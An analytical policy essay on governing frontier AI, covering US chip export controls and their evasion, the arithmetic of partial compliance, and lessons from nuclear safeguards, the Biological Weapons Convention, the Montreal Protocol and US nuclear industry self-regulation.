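- It can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving a restricted customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- A supplier that cannot get information about a data centre's customers must presume the worst, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
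- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, though recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month.
- Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

If each chip delivers about 3.5 × 10²¹ useful FLOP in 100 days, 750 chips would need about a year to train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A Chinese developer that relied on one site of that size would fall behind. But the threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a developer might rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. The developer could not easily train one large model that way, but it could serve many customers or run many experiments.

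Officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule could turn out strict or generous. The rule also exempts systems that recommend videos and products. The same chips can train a language model, so inspectors would have to check that a company claiming the exemption was telling the truth.

The evidence on whether the earlier controls worked is mixed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is strong evidence that the controls worked, because he had little reason to flatter American policy. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China that year. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant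 Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies are barred from selling to China. His claim comes from a social media post. Even if it is true, the companies may have rented the chips abroad, where the rules were looser until November.

US policy on chip exports to China has also changed. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for the US government receiving a quarter of the revenue. This change makes it harder to judge what consistent controls would have achieved.

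Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier, so the chip controls have clearly failed to keep them away from it. The controls may still have kept the gap from closing, but nobody can know how China would have done without them. Its developers might have had several times as many chips. Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips and train more efficiently, so any effect could shrink over time. A chip register and regular inspections would make evasion harder, but both need the cooperation of the countries where the chips are. Malaysia's trade minister recently made a useful start by saying that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

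### When one defector is enough

Oversight can be useful even if some criminals and states do not comply, depending on how many people could cause the harm and at what stage the rule applies.

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of a system and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 9.6%. If nine accept rules that cut their own risk to 0.1% and the tenth refuses, that chance falls to about 1.9%. The developer that refuses accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, but the total is still only about a fifth of what it was.

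Suppose 1,000 criminals have a dangerous model, any one of them could cause a disaster on their own, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. Disaster is almost certain. Even a programme that stopped 900 of them would leave a 63% chance of disaster. In this case the critics are right, and rules aimed at users are close to useless.

But the criminals first had to get the model from someone. If three developers can build it and each has a 20% chance of releasing it openly, the chance that criminals get it is 49%. Rules that stop two of them from releasing it reduce that to 20%. If ten developers can build it and the rules still cover only two, the chance falls only from 89% to 83%. Partial oversight can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but only while few developers have a capability.

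Hacking has moved quickly towards the second situation. In April 2026 AISI saw its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed American models, and by September anyone could download GLM-5.3. One Chinese company's decision to release it ended most of the advantage of keeping the American models closed, so an agreement that left out China would have gained about five months. Those months were useful because Anthropic gave some defenders access first.

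Biological weapons would be a harder case, because a society cannot repair human bodies the way it repairs software. Rules that prevent or even just delay the spread of a dangerous model are therefore more valuable there. Governments should also strengthen protections that work whichever model a criminal uses, including one whose developer never signed a treaty. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse to make dangerous sequences.

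## What do earlier attempts at international control show?

Of their past attempts to control dangerous technologies, governments did best with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because measurements of the air could expose cheating and countries outside the treaty lost trade. They did worst with biological weapons. The Soviet Union broke the treaty banning them for at least 17 years and faced almost no penalty.

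Those two cases, nuclear safeguards, and the inspection of American nuclear plants by their own industry each isolate one difficulty in overseeing frontier AI. Four chosen cases cannot give a success rate, because a different four might look better or worse. We also cannot know what would have happened without the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports similar cautions in some of them.

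### Nuclear safeguards and what inspectors missed in Iraq

The first American plan would have gone much further than inspections by giving an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, the Soviet Union rejected the version presented to the UN in 1946, known as the Baruch Plan, because it saw the plan as an attempt to consolidate the American lead. States created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970.

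The NPT is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the treaty contains the commitments, and the IAEA checks whether states keep them.

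The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not disarmed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own.

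Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors in. Under the rules of the time, a state declared its nuclear material, and inspectors mainly checked that none of it had gone missing. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check the reactor fuel. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. The IAEA had the power to request special inspections but had never used it to look for an undeclared site. It discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

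*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq. That is a large exception, because finding a secret weapons programme is the hardest part of the job. An inspector who only counted chips in declared data centres could similarly miss undeclared ones.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, equipment factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can test soil and surfaces for traces of secret work, and can visit many places on 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

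*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an AI agency could start small, as nuclear safeguards did. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and they grew into an extensive system that most countries respect. But the nuclear system took about forty years to reach the Additional Protocol, and it needed a serious failure to get there.

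Good inspections also don't determine what governments do with the results. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage supports such an agency but points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran when Israel and the United States bombed the country in 2025.

### The biological weapons ban had no inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, negotiators had dealt with biological and chemical weapons together until Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to this in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans members from ever developing, producing or stockpiling germs or toxins for hostile use, but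 it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the Biological Weapons Convention's official records, but it was also expanding its own biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) describe how Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, ran a secret project to create disease strains that had never existed in nature. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to check.

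Most of what outsiders know came from people who had worked in the programme. The director of one Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in 1989, and the organisation's deputy director left for the United States in 1992. Even they saw only part of it because, according to a National Defense University paper, Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about the highest-level decisions. Whistleblowers can expose a secret programme, but perhaps only after many years.

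The lack of inspectors may also have encouraged the cheating. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's argument that American intelligence had spread false stories about a secret US programme. Soviet officials wrongly believed that the Americans were still making anthrax weapons, and seem to have increased their own production as a result. Inspections in both countries might have given each side some of the confidence it needs to show restraint in an assurance game, although Soviet leaders could have assumed that the Americans were hiding the real laboratories.

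Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biological defence laboratories. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the convention as an example of how talks on verification often fail. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the present position in the former Soviet Union "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders don't know what three Russian military laboratories have done since 1992 (quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

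The ban still has some value, since governments no longer openly claim a right to these weapons. But Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop them would have the same weakness. A legitimate vaccine project and a weapons project can use similar equipment, and researchers on either could ask an AI model similar questions.

### The ozone treaty changed what companies and countries wanted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop making them if the science proved the harm, but it campaigned against regulation for a decade and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980.

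DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs in September 1986. By then British scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont faced a possible American law that would not bind its foreign competitors. It also thought it could sell substitutes within about five years, but they would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. A global rule would therefore protect DuPont from unregulated foreign competitors and create a market for its substitutes.

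The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them altogether, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. Some substitutes were not ready when governments signed the treaty, but the rules gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

Frontier developers are in a harder position than DuPont was. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. They also have no safer product that could replace a frontier model in every use. Specialised systems could do some of the same work, such as predicting protein shapes, but they would not satisfy a company that wants an automated programmer. A rule that required safeguards but still let companies sell their models would put them in a position closer to DuPont's than a halt would.

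Governments also had reason to join. The treaty banned members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later extended the import ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Gallagher recounts that sixty countries met in London in June 1990 to renegotiate the protocol and created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. The fund would start with $160 million and rise to $240 million if China and India joined. India had planned to make and use more CFCs. But it joined in 1992 as its export market shrank and the fund offered to pay for the switch, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

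In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains how trade restrictions can change a country's decision once enough others have joined. Suppose each of eleven countries gains 1 from trading the controlled goods with each of the other ten, and complying with the treaty costs each country 4. These numbers are invented and leave out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, which a country gets mostly from the others' efforts whether it joins or not.

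Suppose a country trades with ten others, its trade with each is worth 1, and complying with the treaty costs 4. If *n* of the others are members, the country loses *n* in trade by staying out. If it joins, it pays 4 and loses its trade with the 10 − *n* outsiders. No country wants to go first, because joining costs less than staying out only once eight others have joined. If a fund pays the whole cost of complying, six are enough. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the problem of going first by taking effect only once countries that used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it.

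The United States needed little persuading to cut CFCs. Government estimates that Barrett uses suggest that the cuts would have cost $21 billion and brought Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. No comparable estimate exists for slowing AI, and the Trump administration believes that slowing it unilaterally would be a serious loss.

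The trade restrictions had limits that matter for AI. In 1993 members decided it was impractical to ban imports of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. An import ban on goods made with uncertified AI would meet the same problem. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) also warns that very strong trade restrictions may lack credibility because they hurt the countries that impose them. Refusing all American AI services would be much more expensive than restricting trade in the small CFC market, so American officials might not believe the threat.

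Some producers cheated. Scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a 2019 study, which Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite, traced much of the increase to China. Emissions soon fell again. Monitoring stations had detected the gas in the air, so the scientists did not need to enter a factory. A secret AI training run uses electricity and produces heat, but it leaves nothing in the atmosphere that would identify it.

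### American nuclear operators inspected one another

Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The operator's chief executive hears the results in private, and once a year the chief executives see how their plants compare. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times because of unexpected problems. By 1990 the figure was below two, although stricter government rules also contributed to the drop.

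The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), regards INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. He attributes this to executives' fear, after Three Mile Island, that one more bad accident would shut down the whole industry, hence his title. Devanney, a critic of government nuclear regulation, points out that they also had a financial reason. If an accident at one plant causes more damage than its insurance covers, American law requires all the operators to contribute. A plant outside INPO would also find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

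Peer pressure sometimes worked only with the government's help. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left the following year.

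POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an official at the nuclear regulator who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". He may have been right about its everyday work, but an industry can take a regulator seriously even if the regulator rarely closes plants, because each closure is so expensive.

Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, warn that some ways of managing risk cannot move from one industry to another. Most nuclear operators were local monopolies in INPO's early years, so a company would lose no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and either might gain business if the other had an accident.

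A law could require every frontier AI developer to contribute when one of them caused more damage than it could pay for. Each would then have a reason to inspect the others and to insist on high standards. The contributions would have to be large enough to matter to companies that spend billions on a single data centre. Sharing the bill would also partly answer the objection that no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, though even the companies' combined wealth might be too small.

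INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to admit mistakes but leaves the public unable to judge them. The approach has been harder to extend abroad. Operators founded a worldwide association in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, but a survey by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that the industry had learned unevenly from accidents, especially across national borders.

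### How the cases compare with frontier AI

| Case | Who held the technology | How visible violations were | Was there a substitute? | What non-members lost | Years from warning to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Mostly governments | Visible at declared sites; often hidden elsewhere | Nuclear power without weapons; protection by an ally | Much of the trade in nuclear technology | 24, from the first control plan in 1946 to the NPT |
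| Biological Weapons Convention | Mostly governments | Almost invisible | Other weapons | Almost nothing | 50, from the 1925 ban on use to the ban on possession |
| Montreal Protocol | Private manufacturers | Visible in the atmosphere | Yes, within a few years | Trade in CFCs and some products; money from the fund | 15, from 1974 to 1989 |
| American nuclear operators | Electricity companies | Visible to visiting engineers | None needed, since plants stayed open | Insurance, in practice | Under one after the accident, though INPO's standards are not law |
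| Frontier AI | Private companies | Large data centres are visible; the work inside mostly is not | Only for some uses | Nothing yet | No worldwide rule three years after Bletchley |

The dates depend on what counts as a warning. Private companies develop frontier AI, as they did CFCs, but violations could be nearly as hard to detect as those in a biological laboratory. Governments can't easily change either fact, but they have more say over what non-members lose, because they control access to their markets and to chips. They could also offer benefits to those who join, as the ozone fund did.

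### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Many supporters of AI oversight use the IAEA as their model, which many scholars think is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has only a few. Second, a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but no material is as essential to AI, since people can smuggle chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, a single crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually.

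The last reason does the most to make a limit hard to draft. A nuclear treaty can forbid the first bomb, but an AI treaty has to set a threshold on a rising scale and keep moving it. The argument about materials is weaker because the supply chain for chips is still unusually concentrated, even though chips are harder to control than plutonium.

Afina and Lewis add that, unlike software, uranium and plutonium leave measurable traces. They also wrote in 2023, before the break-ins of 2026, that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, argues that such incidents are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure of the kind Hiroshima did.

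Historians have answered some of the objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was never obvious and that states had to negotiate it. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because failures are also instructive. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that China will reject any AI agreement that seems to lock in an American lead.

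Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also finds the nuclear comparison helpful for showing how much harm one person's decision can cause. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. For the United States and China, the two tasks overlap, because their national regulators would have to enforce an international rule.

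### Which functions could carry over

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, list eight functions, such as setting standards and controlling inputs. They group these into four possible institutions rather than choosing a single institutional model.

A scientific commission on AI could be modelled on the UN's climate panel, an approach that also appeals to Afina and Lewis. The UN's AI panel now does much of the work such a commission would do. But it has far less research to summarise than the climate panel, which drew on 14,000 scientific papers for one assessment, according to Ho and colleagues.

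A governance organisation could set AI standards and check whether countries apply them. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air safety, and states can refuse flights from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force does something similar for money laundering, and many countries outside it follow its standards. This approach probably transfers best to AI, because national regulators do most of the inspecting. Standards take a long time to negotiate, so Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries may have to deal with urgent risks first. However, countries that had no say in the group's rules may be harder to recruit later.

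A joint research project could give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models, as CERN gives physicists a shared accelerator. But companies might refuse to share their best models, and the project could draw safety experts away from the companies where they are most needed.

The last institution would give more countries access to advanced AI, perhaps in return for accepting safety rules. The NPT and the ozone fund both offered members something similar. Such access can be misused, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI body could reduce that risk by offering access to hosted models and keeping the weights, so it could cut off any country that misused them.
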